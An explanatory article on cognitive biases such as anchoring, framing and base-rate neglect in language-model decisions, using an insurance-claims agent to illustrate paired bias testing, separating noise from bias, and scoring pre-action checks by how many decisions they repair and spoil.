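# Cognitive biases in AI decisions and the checks made before a decision takes effect

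## What a biased AI decision is and where a check can intervene

A cognitive bias in an AI system is a systematic shift in its decisions caused by something that should not affect them, or a systematic departure from a correct answer that can be computed. These biases now matter in practice because large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, recommend or make decisions on insurance claims, purchases, diagnoses, hiring and computer code. An irrelevant number, the order of the options or the model's own earlier choice can change such a decision. Many firms therefore use a pre-action check, a step between the model's proposal and its effect that can pass, change or block the proposal, or refer it to someone else. The reviewer is the model, program or person that carries out the check. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a check that corrects some decisions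 will usually introduce errors into others that were right.

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through other software, settles household insurance claims. A policyholder submits a €3,500 invoice for replacing a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe. She pays the first €300 herself, so the insurer owes her €3,200. Her letter mentions that a neighbour got €9,000 from another company after a fire, and the agent proposes to pay €4,100. Given the same file without that sentence, it proposes €3,200. Across hundreds of similar files, a high figure from somebody else's claim also raises the proposed payment. The neighbour's €9,000 is the trigger, the feature of a case that sets off the bias. A paired test gives the agent the same case with and without the trigger and compares the decisions.

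### A definition by behaviour

That account does not depend on what happens inside the model. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines bias as systematic and reproducible deviation from correct answers in tasks where the answer can be computed. It tests a model on each case once with a trigger and once without, and counts only the difference as bias. In one family of tests, where the model had to choose between two options, the choice depended on which option came first in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B, both now fairly old models.

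Their definition suits a claims agent better than a hiring tool, because a policy often fixes the amount owed, while nobody can compute which of two applicants deserved the interview. But if swapping the two names on the list regularly changes who gets the interview, the order has influenced the choice, and we can tell without knowing who deserved it. This is why the definition above has two parts.

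The word "cognitive" may still look like a claim about minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have mental states, keeps the term for convenience and paraphrases it neutrally as "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance". This definition is wide enough to include some odd cases, such as a model that regularly miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". As the paper explains, this usually happens because the model receives the word in a few chunks and has no direct access to single letters. The error is therefore closer to a problem of perception than to one of judgment.

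Experiments also give reason not to infer human thinking from human-looking errors. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly equal value, and that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference shows no liking for Tenits as such, since 12 is more than 11, but the models went on to favour Tenits. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the stronger it was in the models' later choices, even though the summaries described it as a bias. A model can evidently acquire a human bias by copying descriptions of it, so a remedy that works on people because of how they reason may not work on a model.

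### Where the idea comes from

The concept comes from research on people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people assess probabilities and quantities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are "quite useful" but sometimes produce severe and systematic errors. Two of their experiments correspond to the two halves of the definition.

In one, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce it. The effect can be detected without knowing the true percentage, because the two groups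 differed only in a number that everyone had seen come from a wheel. The neighbour's €9,000 is the same kind of anchor.

In the other experiment, the judgments have to be compared with a computed answer. Participants read short descriptions of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants knew that the group had 70 engineers, others that it had 30. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior odds with new evidence, the odds for the same description should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition as in the second. The judgments were essentially the same in both. Even when a description contained no useful information ("a 30 year old man", married, well liked by colleagues), people said 50%, although the right answers were 70% in the first condition and 30% in the second.

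### Random error, missing knowledge, discrimination

A wrong payment can have other causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Bias is most easily confused with random error, or noise. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview about their book on noise, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony give the example of several people estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take. The average error is the bias, and the spread of the estimates is the noise. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) describes an audit at one insurer that found a median difference of 43% between the payouts that human claims adjusters set for identical claims. Executives surveyed for the book had expected expert judgments to vary by about 10%.

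Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If every judgment equals the true value plus a constant shift b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the mean of n judgments still contains all of b, but its random error has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes a conversation in which Kahneman says that averaging twelve underwriters' judgments of the same risk removes the noise but leaves the bias. A claims agent that reads the neighbour's figure twelve times and averages the results will therefore consistently arrive at an amount that is too high.

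Language models have both problems. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering, reviews evidence that their outputs vary from run to run even under settings meant to prevent this. A single pair of decisions, €4,100 with the trigger and €3,200 without, could differ by chance. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that grade computer code, therefore examines separately whether a cue in the instructions shifts the verdict and whether the verdict repeats when nothing changes.

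Bias and noise are sometimes hard to tell apart. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) roughened the wording of texts with features such as colloquial filler words and recorded how often a model's verdict flipped. Colloquial filler flipped about 12% of verdicts for a Llama model, while single changes of this kind flipped around 2% for the GPT model in the study. The locally run models always chose the most probable next word, so their flips were caused by the wording. Such flips look random across letters from different claimants, but for any one letter they are a reproducible effect of something irrelevant, and therefore bias. When the wording also varies, attributing every flip to the one trigger under study overstates that trigger's effect.

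Errors from missing knowledge differ from bias. If the file lacks an amendment to the policy, the agent will get the sum wrong with or without the neighbour's €9,000, and supplying the amendment fixes the error. But some apparent biases are partly due to missing knowledge, including a bias in handling probabilities that was thought to be hard to correct. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After they learned to translate the percentages into counts of patients, 87% could.

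A cognitive bias is not always discriminatory, since an anchor may inflate every claimant's payment alike, and a rule that the system applies with perfect consistency may still treat one group worse. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) distinguishes cognitive biases from cultural, ethnic and gender biases, and reports behaviour consistent with cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgment situations. Cognitive bias and discrimination overlap when a sign of group membership, such as a claimant's surname, triggers the bias. One of Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 examples is a shy, tidy man whom people take for a librarian because he fits the stereotype, though farmers are far more numerous. Huang and colleagues include stereotypes among their four families of bias. A paired test that changes only the surname detects bias triggered by the name, but it will miss a rule that disadvantages a group through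 postcodes.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, has long disputed what Tversky and Kahneman's followers conclude about human judgment. He accuses researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error at all. He argues that a shortcut can suit its environment. In *The Behavioural Economics Guide 2016 (with an intro by Gerd Gigerenzer)*, Collins quotes his example of a rule for shops, which is to treat any customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive. The rule ignores nearly everything else about the customer, but it is likely to do well where the other information matters little, the sample is small and customers behave erratically.

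Gigerenzer's argument about wording is the most relevant to checks. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation, or that 10% are dead. The statements are logically equivalent, but more patients agree to the operation after hearing the first. These patients are responding to real information, though their response is usually diagnosed as a framing bias. They need to know how people fare without the operation. Neither statement includes this, but speakers tend to hint at it through their wording. In experiments that Gigerenzer cites, between 80% and 94% of speakers chose the "survival" wording when fewer patients survived untreated.

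A check can make a decision worse by correcting an apparent bias. For example, a claims agent might receive two surveyors' reports with the same measured damage, one saying that most of the floor is sound and the other that part of it is ruined. The agent pays more on the second report. If surveyors choose the gloomier phrase when they suspect hidden damp, the agent was right to pay more, and a reviewer that forces both payments to the same figure would introduce an error.

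Gigerenzer's objection has little force against the wheel of fortune, because a number that visibly comes from a wheel carries no hint from anybody. It doesn't justify the €4,100 either, because the policy fixes the sum. It has most force in the many cases where a cue is usually irrelevant but sometimes informative. So before a check is built, someone who knows the trade must establish that the trigger really should make no difference. Gigerenzer also complains that research has produced little evidence that alleged biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness. A claims department is better placed to find such evidence, because it can compare what it paid with what it owed.

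### One claim, from file to payment

The burst-pipe claim starts as a case file containing the letter, the invoice, photographs and the policy. The agent reads the file and the insurer's instructions, then proposes a payment of €4,100. A check may follow before the insurer pays.

A safeguard can change what the agent reads before it decides. A program could remove the amounts in other people's claims from the letter, or the instructions could include a warning against relying on them. Neither measure is strictly a pre-action check, because the agent has not proposed anything yet, but one can score both the same way, by how many decisions they correct and how many they make wrong.

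The insurer has more options once the model has proposed €4,100. It can ask the same model to reconsider or rate its decision, which is self-review. It can give the file and the proposal to a different model, though the neighbour's figure will still be in the file. It can run the case again without that figure and see whether the answer changes. Or it can use ordinary code to block any payment above the invoice minus the policyholder's share. The code is the most reliable check for this claim, but only because the policy's limit can be calculated by subtraction.

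The last place to intervene is human review. A claims handler can approve the AI's proposal, change it or send it back. This review is subject to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Real insurers already differ in how many claims reach that desk. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes a claim for AUD 250 of food that spoiled in a power cut. Separate agents verify the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, another sets the payout, and an audit agent writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. In the company's German pet insurance, software handled 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Automated claims systems of this type send a case to human experts when they are uncertain about it. This is sensible for illegible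 invoices but offers less protection against bias, because a system can make an anchored proposal without showing any uncertainty.

### Counting what a check repairs and spoils

Three rates describe what a check does to a stream of decisions. The base error rate, p, is the share of decisions that are wrong without the check. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those wrong decisions that become right once the check is in place, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of right decisions that become wrong. Out of N decisions, pN are wrong at the outset and the check repairs r of them; (1 − p)N are right and it spoils d of them. Subtract and divide by N, and the change in the share of right decisions is

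p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Take 1,000 claims of which the agent gets 100 wrong, and a check with r = 40% and d = 3%.

| | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without it (100) | 40 | 60 |
| Right without it (900) | 873 | 27 |

The check corrects 40 wrong decisions and spoils 27 right ones, a net gain of 13 that raises the share of right decisions from 90% to 91.3%. The disruption rate is only 3%, compared with a recovery rate of 40%, but it applies to nine times as many cases. At a disruption rate of 6%, the check would spoil 54 decisions and leave the insurer worse off than with no check.

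A false alarm is a reviewer's objection to a decision that was right. It spoils the decision only if the agent changes it in response. The reviewer might raise 90 false alarms over these claims and the agent might change only 27 of the decisions, so 27 would be spoiled. How the agent responds to an objection therefore matters as much as how well the reviewer detects errors.

The rates and the formula come from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model to predict when an AI agent was about to fail at a task, and let it either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. Given one failing and one succeeding run, the model ranked the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet when it undid actions on a set of research questions, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38%. On simulated household chores, intervening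 helped. In a 50-task pilot with the agent Qwen-3-8B, r was only about 12% and d was 56%, but the agent failed 89% of the time without intervention. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, and the measured gain from undoing actions was 4.7. Whether a check helps therefore depends on the system it checks, and on whether the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs of the same tasks, with and without the predictor, and averaged the success rates over two or three repetitions. If an agent's results vary randomly between runs, this comparison would show some "recoveries" and "disruptions" even if the predictor did nothing. On average these cancel in the net change, but they inflate both r and d. An insurer can avoid the problem by storing the agent's proposal and applying the check to that same proposal. Any difference between the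 €4,100 and the final payment is then due to the check.

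## Testing a decision system for biases

A paired test of the claims agent has to separate the effect of the neighbour's payout from chance variation. The tester lists the triggers that real cases contain, writes matched versions of each case, and runs every version several times. The tester then subtracts the variation between identical runs and reports the remaining shift with its uncertainty.

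### Listing triggers and writing matched versions

The list of possible biases should start from real files. A claims handler who rereads a few dozen letters will notice sums from other people's claims, a builder's first rough estimate, an angry tone or invoices in an odd order. People mostly look for biases they already know, so a language model can help extend the list. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 sample cases from each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and asked what might sway a decision. A program then wrote versions of many more cases with and without each suggested feature and gave them to seven other models. The results showed familiar triggers, such as gender and race, and some that earlier hand-made tests had missed, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. In hiring, these features shifted the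 share of candidates invited to interview by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Some of them could be relevant to a particular job, so not every shift is an error.

Matched versions should differ only in the trigger. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which tests how models respond to gains and losses, changes only the sentence that states the probabilities. Deleting the sentence about a neighbour's claim from a claimant's letter also shortens the letter and removes the mention of a fire. A better control keeps the sentence but omits the sum: "My neighbour also had to claim last year, after a fire."

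An experiment by Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, shows the value of a good control. They gave AI agents a record of ten earlier, unproductive searches, then measured how often the agents switched to a more productive line of search. With no record, the model Qwen3-Next always switched. With the record of unproductive searches, it switched in 23.5% of cases, a drop of 76.5 points. But with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, it switched in 87% of cases, so 13 of those points came from having a long record, whatever its content.

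### Subtracting the noise

Repeating a question unchanged can alter the conclusion about whether a model is biased. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which three OpenAI models answered multiple-choice exam questions with the options in different orders, and also answered each question twice in the same order. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer 21.0% of the time when the order changed and 16.8% of the time when nothing changed, so the order accounts for only about 4 percentage points of what would otherwise look like a serious bias. For GPT-6.1 Sol the two rates were 1.6% and 1.7%, which shows no sign of an order effect.

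Comparing how often choices change across rewordings and across identical repeats requires the same number of each. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 17.1% of models' two-way choices changed at least once across five equivalent wordings of a question, but five wordings give a choice more chances to change than three identical repeats do. With three of each, 10.5% of choices changed across wordings and 6.3% across repeats, a difference of 4.25 percentage points (95% interval 0.97 to 7.47).

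A tester has to measure the noise on the system under test, because it varies a lot between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two identical runs differed on 221 of 4,116 answers, or 5.37%. DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for 32 of these differences and Gemini 3.7 Flash for none. With only two runs, a tester cannot tell ordinary noise from a temporary problem at the company that hosts the model. Making more runs and alternating the versions is safer, so that a temporary problem affects both versions.

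Simple rules can set how large a gap between scores must be to count as a difference. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, starts with three repeats of every condition. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, it treats two single runs as different only when their scores are at least 1.96·√2·σ (about 2.8σ) apart. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) also accounts for the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible cases. It requires a change of more than twice this uncertainty or twice the variation between runs, whichever is larger.

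### A worked example

Suppose the insurer tests its agent on six files, running each version five times. All the numbers are invented. The last three columns give averages over the five runs, in euros.

| File | Owed | Without the neighbour's sum | With it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: burst pipe | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4,100 | 900 |
| B: storm damage | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,650 | 200 |
| C: leaking washing machine | 780 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 |
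| D: burglary | 2,600 | 2,600 | 3,100 | 500 |
| E: garage fire | 5,100 | 5,040 | 5,440 | 400 |
| F: broken window | 410 | 410 | 510 | 100 |

In file E, one run without the sum subtracted the policyholder's €300 share twice. In files B and F, one of the five runs that included the sum ignored it. Otherwise, all runs of the same version agreed.

First, the insurer can count changed decisions. Two runs of an identical file disagree in 12 of 120 possible pairs, or 10%. A run with the neighbour's sum and a run without it disagree in 115 of 150 pairs, or 77%. The sum therefore adds 67 percentage points of disagreement. The insurer has to subtract the 10% because random error can only increase the count of changes.

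The average shift in money needs no such subtraction because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, though they still make the average less certain. The average shift is €350, and the six shifts have a standard deviation of €327. This gives a standard error of 327/√6, or about €134. With only six files, the 95% interval runs from about €7 to €693. The agent probably overpays, but the insurer can't tell whether the problem is trivial or expensive.

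More files would help more than more runs. If the true shift varies between files with standard deviation τ, and single runs vary with standard deviation σ, then n files with k runs of each version give an average shift with a variance of about

(τ² + 2σ²/k) / n.

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the first term, because the sum added €900 to one claim and nothing to another. Twenty-four files with the same spread would narrow the interval to roughly €210 to €490. Treating the 30 runs of each version as 30 independent cases would be a mistake. To avoid it, *MARO* follows a recommendation to take differences question by question and to group related answers when calculating the uncertainty.

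For yes-or-no decisions, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases that models had to approve or deny by rule. The decision changed in only 194 of 6,734 pairs, 88 towards approval and 106 towards denial. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so there is little sign that the stories favoured either outcome. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, compares changes in the two directions in this way. They also corrected for the number of triggers tested. An insurer that tests 20 harmless triggers at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 20.

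### Correct or merely consistent

In the invented example, the agent proposes €1,080 for both versions of file C, so comparing them shows no bias. Both proposals are wrong, however, because the agent did not subtract the policyholder's €300. Checking proposals against the policy would reveal this error, and would also show that the agent is wrong in 6 of 30 runs without the neighbour's sum and in 28 of 30 with it.

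A test can check whether decisions are correct or only whether they are consistent. When the right answer can be computed, correctness is the stronger standard. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, and a screening program flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. An agent that estimates 90% however the claim is worded would pass a consistency test, even though its estimate is far too high.

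Ok and colleagues found the same problem in exam answers. They combined the answers a model gave when a question's options were in one order and when they were reversed. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points.

The standard for a correct answer can itself depend on assumptions. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) takes its correct answers from Bayes' rule or from expected value, the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. Bayes' rule is hard to dispute when the problem supplies all the probabilities, but using expected value assumes that the decision-maker should be indifferent to risk. In an example from *The Bias is in the Details*, a player can take 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150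 coins on average, so taking the certain 100 counts as bias. But a player who cannot afford to lose 50 coins may have good reason to take the 100.

Consistency is often the only standard available, as in hiring, and some tests use it even when they appear to measure accuracy. Huang and colleagues list computable answers among the principles of their benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For their family of judgment biases, however, they count an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own answer without the trigger, so a mistake the model makes both times counts as accurate.

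### Two large surveys

Two surveys have tested many biases across many models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) covers 30 biases that management researchers often discuss, with a paired test for each. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what percentage of a resource to allocate. One version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%, and the other omits this question. GPT-4o adapted the tests to 200 management situations, with five variants per bias and situation, for a total of 30,000 tests. The team checked 300 of them by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

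Twenty models from eight developers then answered each version once, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, answers of 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale score 0.2. The sign is positive if the model's answer shifted in the direction typical of people. All 30 biases appeared in at least some models. Framing, the effect of describing the same facts differently, averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Status-quo bias was negative on average, meaning the models tended to favour change where people tend to prefer leaving things alone. Neither a model's size nor its general capability was clearly related to bias.

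The sign of these scores is important because a large unsigned score may reflect noise rather than bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked its answers at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as they should, but its unsigned scores averaged 0.54, higher than the average for any of the 20 language models, whose mean was 0.36. With only one answer per version, there is no way to distinguish noise from bias.

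In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues tested fewer biases in more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in each with 25 sets of specifics, and presented every version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They gave these to 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected about 2.8 million responses. The share of each model's answers that were consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

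Larger models generally did better. On average, 56% of the improvement came between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the gains then levelled off. The paper also links models above 32 billion parameters to a 39.5% reduction in bias, but describes this once as a reduction "in 39.5% of cases" and once as a reduction of up to 39.5%. The gap between the best and worst of the 45 models is also 39.5 percentage points, so the figure probably reflects the spread across all the models rather than an effect of size.

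More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. The average share of biased answers fell from 39.0% with the sparsest prompts to 34.5% with the fullest. For availability bias, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, the share fell from 27.8% to 12.9% at the fourth level of detail. But the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level. The richer prompts often also asked for objective or accurate answers, so the improvement is not due to detail alone.

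The two surveys report biases of different sizes partly because they measure different things. Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers without subtracting those given to a version of the question that lacked the trigger. Their count therefore includes guesses by weak models that misread the question, since such guesses sometimes land on the biased option. Their percentages show how often models chose the biased option, not how often a trigger changed the decision.

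### Where benchmarks mislead

Some test questions are so famous that a model may already know the answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses one that appears in many textbooks. It describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first option must be at least as likely because it includes the second. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The description now gives the answer, but models can still apply reasoning from the famous puzzle to this trivial one.

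Memory can therefore hide an error or cause one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with lookalikes that had a plain, literal answer, and all nine models tested did worse on the lookalikes. The better a model could complete a riddle's text from memory, the more likely it was to solve the riddle and the less likely it was to solve its lookalike. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that the 21 models it covers could recall items from well-known psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a desired score. Testing on an insurer's own files, with the names and sums changed, largely avoids this problem.

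Small changes in phrasing can also change the measured bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), minimal edits to a prompt reduced the gender-bias score of an older model, Flan-T5-xxl, from 0.80 to 0.19, though the choices offered were the same. Wording can also change how models rank. Claude ranged from third to sixth among eight models across the five wordings in *BiAxisBias*. Errors in the text tend to add apparent bias rather than remove it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* repeated its test on its most fragile model with different random corruptions of the text, and each time bias appeared in 253 to 288 cases and disappeared in at most four. A tester should therefore use several wordings and keep the claimant's spelling mistakes the same in both versions.

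A more serious weakness is that most benchmarks put all the information into one short prompt, while an agent has to find it. Xiao and Yu asked agents questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. Putting the misleading document first made Claude Opus 5 give the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no difference.

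The agents could make only three searches or document openings, and this limit may explain part of the gap. Many also declined to choose an answer. Even so, a test with everything in one prompt would have found no order bias in two models that showed a large one when they searched for the information. If a claims agent opens the invoice and the photographs on its own in actual use, the test should let it do the same.

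### Few tests of current models

Most published results describe models that firms have since replaced. Even *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which compares models' probability judgments with people's, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Newer models may have different biases, and some may have the opposite ones.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 test items from Malberg and colleagues and ran each version ten times on seven models, most of them newer, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All seven still showed anchoring. Framing, on average, moved the models in the opposite direction from people. The average reversal was larger for loss aversion, at −0.586 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its interval ran from −0.914 to 0.031. Each bias had only five items, and their results varied too much to settle the matter. The two studies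 used different scoring, items and models, so Kraishan could not say which difference caused the change. A reviewer that assumes human-like framing could still push such a model further in the wrong direction.

There is little evidence on recent models, and each study covers only a small part of the problem. Xiao and Yu tested several 2026 models on three ways of steering a search, and Ok and colleagues tested three models on the order of exam options. Neither study replaces a broad survey of current models making realistic decisions. Malberg and colleagues warn that no benchmark removes the need to test a model for its specific use. Their entire project cost $793.55 in fees for running models, so an insurer can afford to run such a test and repeat it whenever it changes the model.

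## Biases caused by wording, numbers and defaults

Both policyholders' letters and the insurer's own forms and procedures can bias a claims agent. A form may show a number before the field for an estimate, or describe the same payment as a saving in one file and an overrun in the next. Procedures also set the default outcome if nobody acts.

### Anchoring

Anchoring shifts an estimate towards a number that came before it, such as the neighbour's €9,000. The number can also come from a form. Suppose a form asks whether the damage exceeds €10,000, because larger claims need a surveyor, and then asks for an estimate. Given the same photographs, an agent's median estimate is €5,400 with this form and €3,000 with one that mentions €2,000 instead. Psychologists divide the difference between the estimates (€2,400) by the difference between the anchors (€8,000) to get an anchoring index, here 0.3.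 An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. In studies of people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions. A language model drafted the questions, and people selected those whose answers the models were unlikely to know. Sixty worked like the insurer's form. For example, a model first said whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimated the number. The other forty began with a sentence containing an irrelevant number. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about a pelican's weight. Most models answered each version of a question 100 times.

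A question counted as anchored if the shift was both statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 for the first type of question or an average change of more than 20% for the second. By this standard, the models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions. The standard is strict for practical purposes, since the insurer's form, with its index of 0.3, would count as unanchored even though it moved the estimate by €2,400.

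Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did best by a small margin. Qwen3-235B showed anchoring on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, which does not reason this way. On the questions with irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. These models also differ in many other ways, so a better test would run one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

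In these three models, anchoring was much more common on fjord-type questions (32% to 37%) than on slot-machine-type questions (5% to 15%). The two types have different thresholds, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap fits Gigerenzer's point about hints. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have had a reason to pick that number, and a model that does not know the answer can sensibly take it into account. The slot machine's 114 offers no such hint, and neither does the insurer's €10,000, an administrative threshold that gives no information about this particular kitchen.

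Results from a single famous question can be misleading. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues asked four large models an anchoring question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, 100 times each. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered rationally every time, Llama 3 70B followed the anchor every time, and Claude 3 Opus followed it 57% of the time. GPT-4 and Gemini may have ignored the anchor because the question was in their training data, which would not help them with an anchor in a policyholder's letter.

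Huang, Bie and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two small models, with little success. Llama-3.1-8B showed anchoring on 35% of questions at first, 37% when asked to think carefully, and 51% when given background facts. Asking it to set a standard for its answer and then rethink the question lowered the rate to 25%, but this did not help Qwen2.5-7B.

### Framing

Framing occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a decision. Bini and colleagues tested for it with a pair of choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979.

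| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Gift at the start | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Certain option | Win $500, total $1,500 | Lose $500, total $1,500 |
| Gamble, 50:50 | Win $1,000 or nothing, total $2,000 or $1,000 | Lose $1,000 or nothing, total $1,000 or $2,000 |

The final totals are the same in both versions. If u is the value a person places on a total, the certain option is better whenever u(1,500) is greater than ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000), so the person should make the same choice in both versions. But most people take the certain $500 in the first version and gamble in the second. They treat the gift as a starting point and judge the rest as gains or losses from it.

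GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all switched between the certain option and the gamble in the same way, in each of 100 runs. Llama 3 70B always took the certain option. Both versions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, so the three models that switched made inconsistent choices within a single answer. The study counted only choosing the certain option in both versions as rational. Gambling in both would also be consistent, though it shows an appetite for risk.

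The same thing can happen when an insurer sets money aside for a disputed claim. Suppose it can settle for €1,500 or go to arbitration, where it has an equal chance of paying €1,000 or €2,000. If it has set aside €2,000, settling saves €500 for certain, while arbitration saves €1,000 or nothing. If it has set aside €1,000, settling means an overrun of €500, while arbitration means an overrun of €1,000 or none. An agent with the human pattern would settle in the first case and go to arbitration in the second, although the possible payments are the same.

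Another of the study's questions is whether to drive five minutes to save $5 on a calculator. People are more willing to go when the calculator costs $15 than when it costs $125, although the saving and the drive are the same. GPT-4 followed this pattern in 81% of runs, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B did so in all of them. A claims agent with this bias would request a second quote to save €50 on a €150 repair but not on a €1,250 one.

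### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means judging how likely something is from a description while ignoring how common it is. Suppose vague wording is nine times as common in fraudulent burglary claims as in honest ones. In a region where one claim in ten is fraudulent, vague wording raises the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 9:9, or a 50% chance. Where one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, it raises them from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8%. An agent that puts the chance at 60% in both regions has ignored the base rate.

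Bini and colleagues tested models for base-rate neglect using Kahneman and Tversky's problem of the engineers and lawyers. They put both versions of the problem, which differ in the proportion of engineers, in one prompt. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational estimates in every run. Claude 3 Opus never gave a rational estimate, though only 10% of its answers matched the typical human error.

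The engineers problem is an easy test, however, because it is well known and showing both versions together makes it obvious that the number of engineers matters. A burglary file seldom includes the local fraud rate, so an agent that solves the engineers problem perfectly might still overestimate fraud because it didn't know the rate and never looked it up.

### Larger models, preferences and beliefs

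These questions belong to a set of sixteen, of which six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues counted a preference as rational if it fitted expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each final outcome by its probability. They counted a belief as rational if it followed from the evidence by Bayes' rule. They called an answer human-like if it matched the error people usually make.

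The study covered twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each company. All of them came out in 2023 or 2024 except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper dates to 2022.

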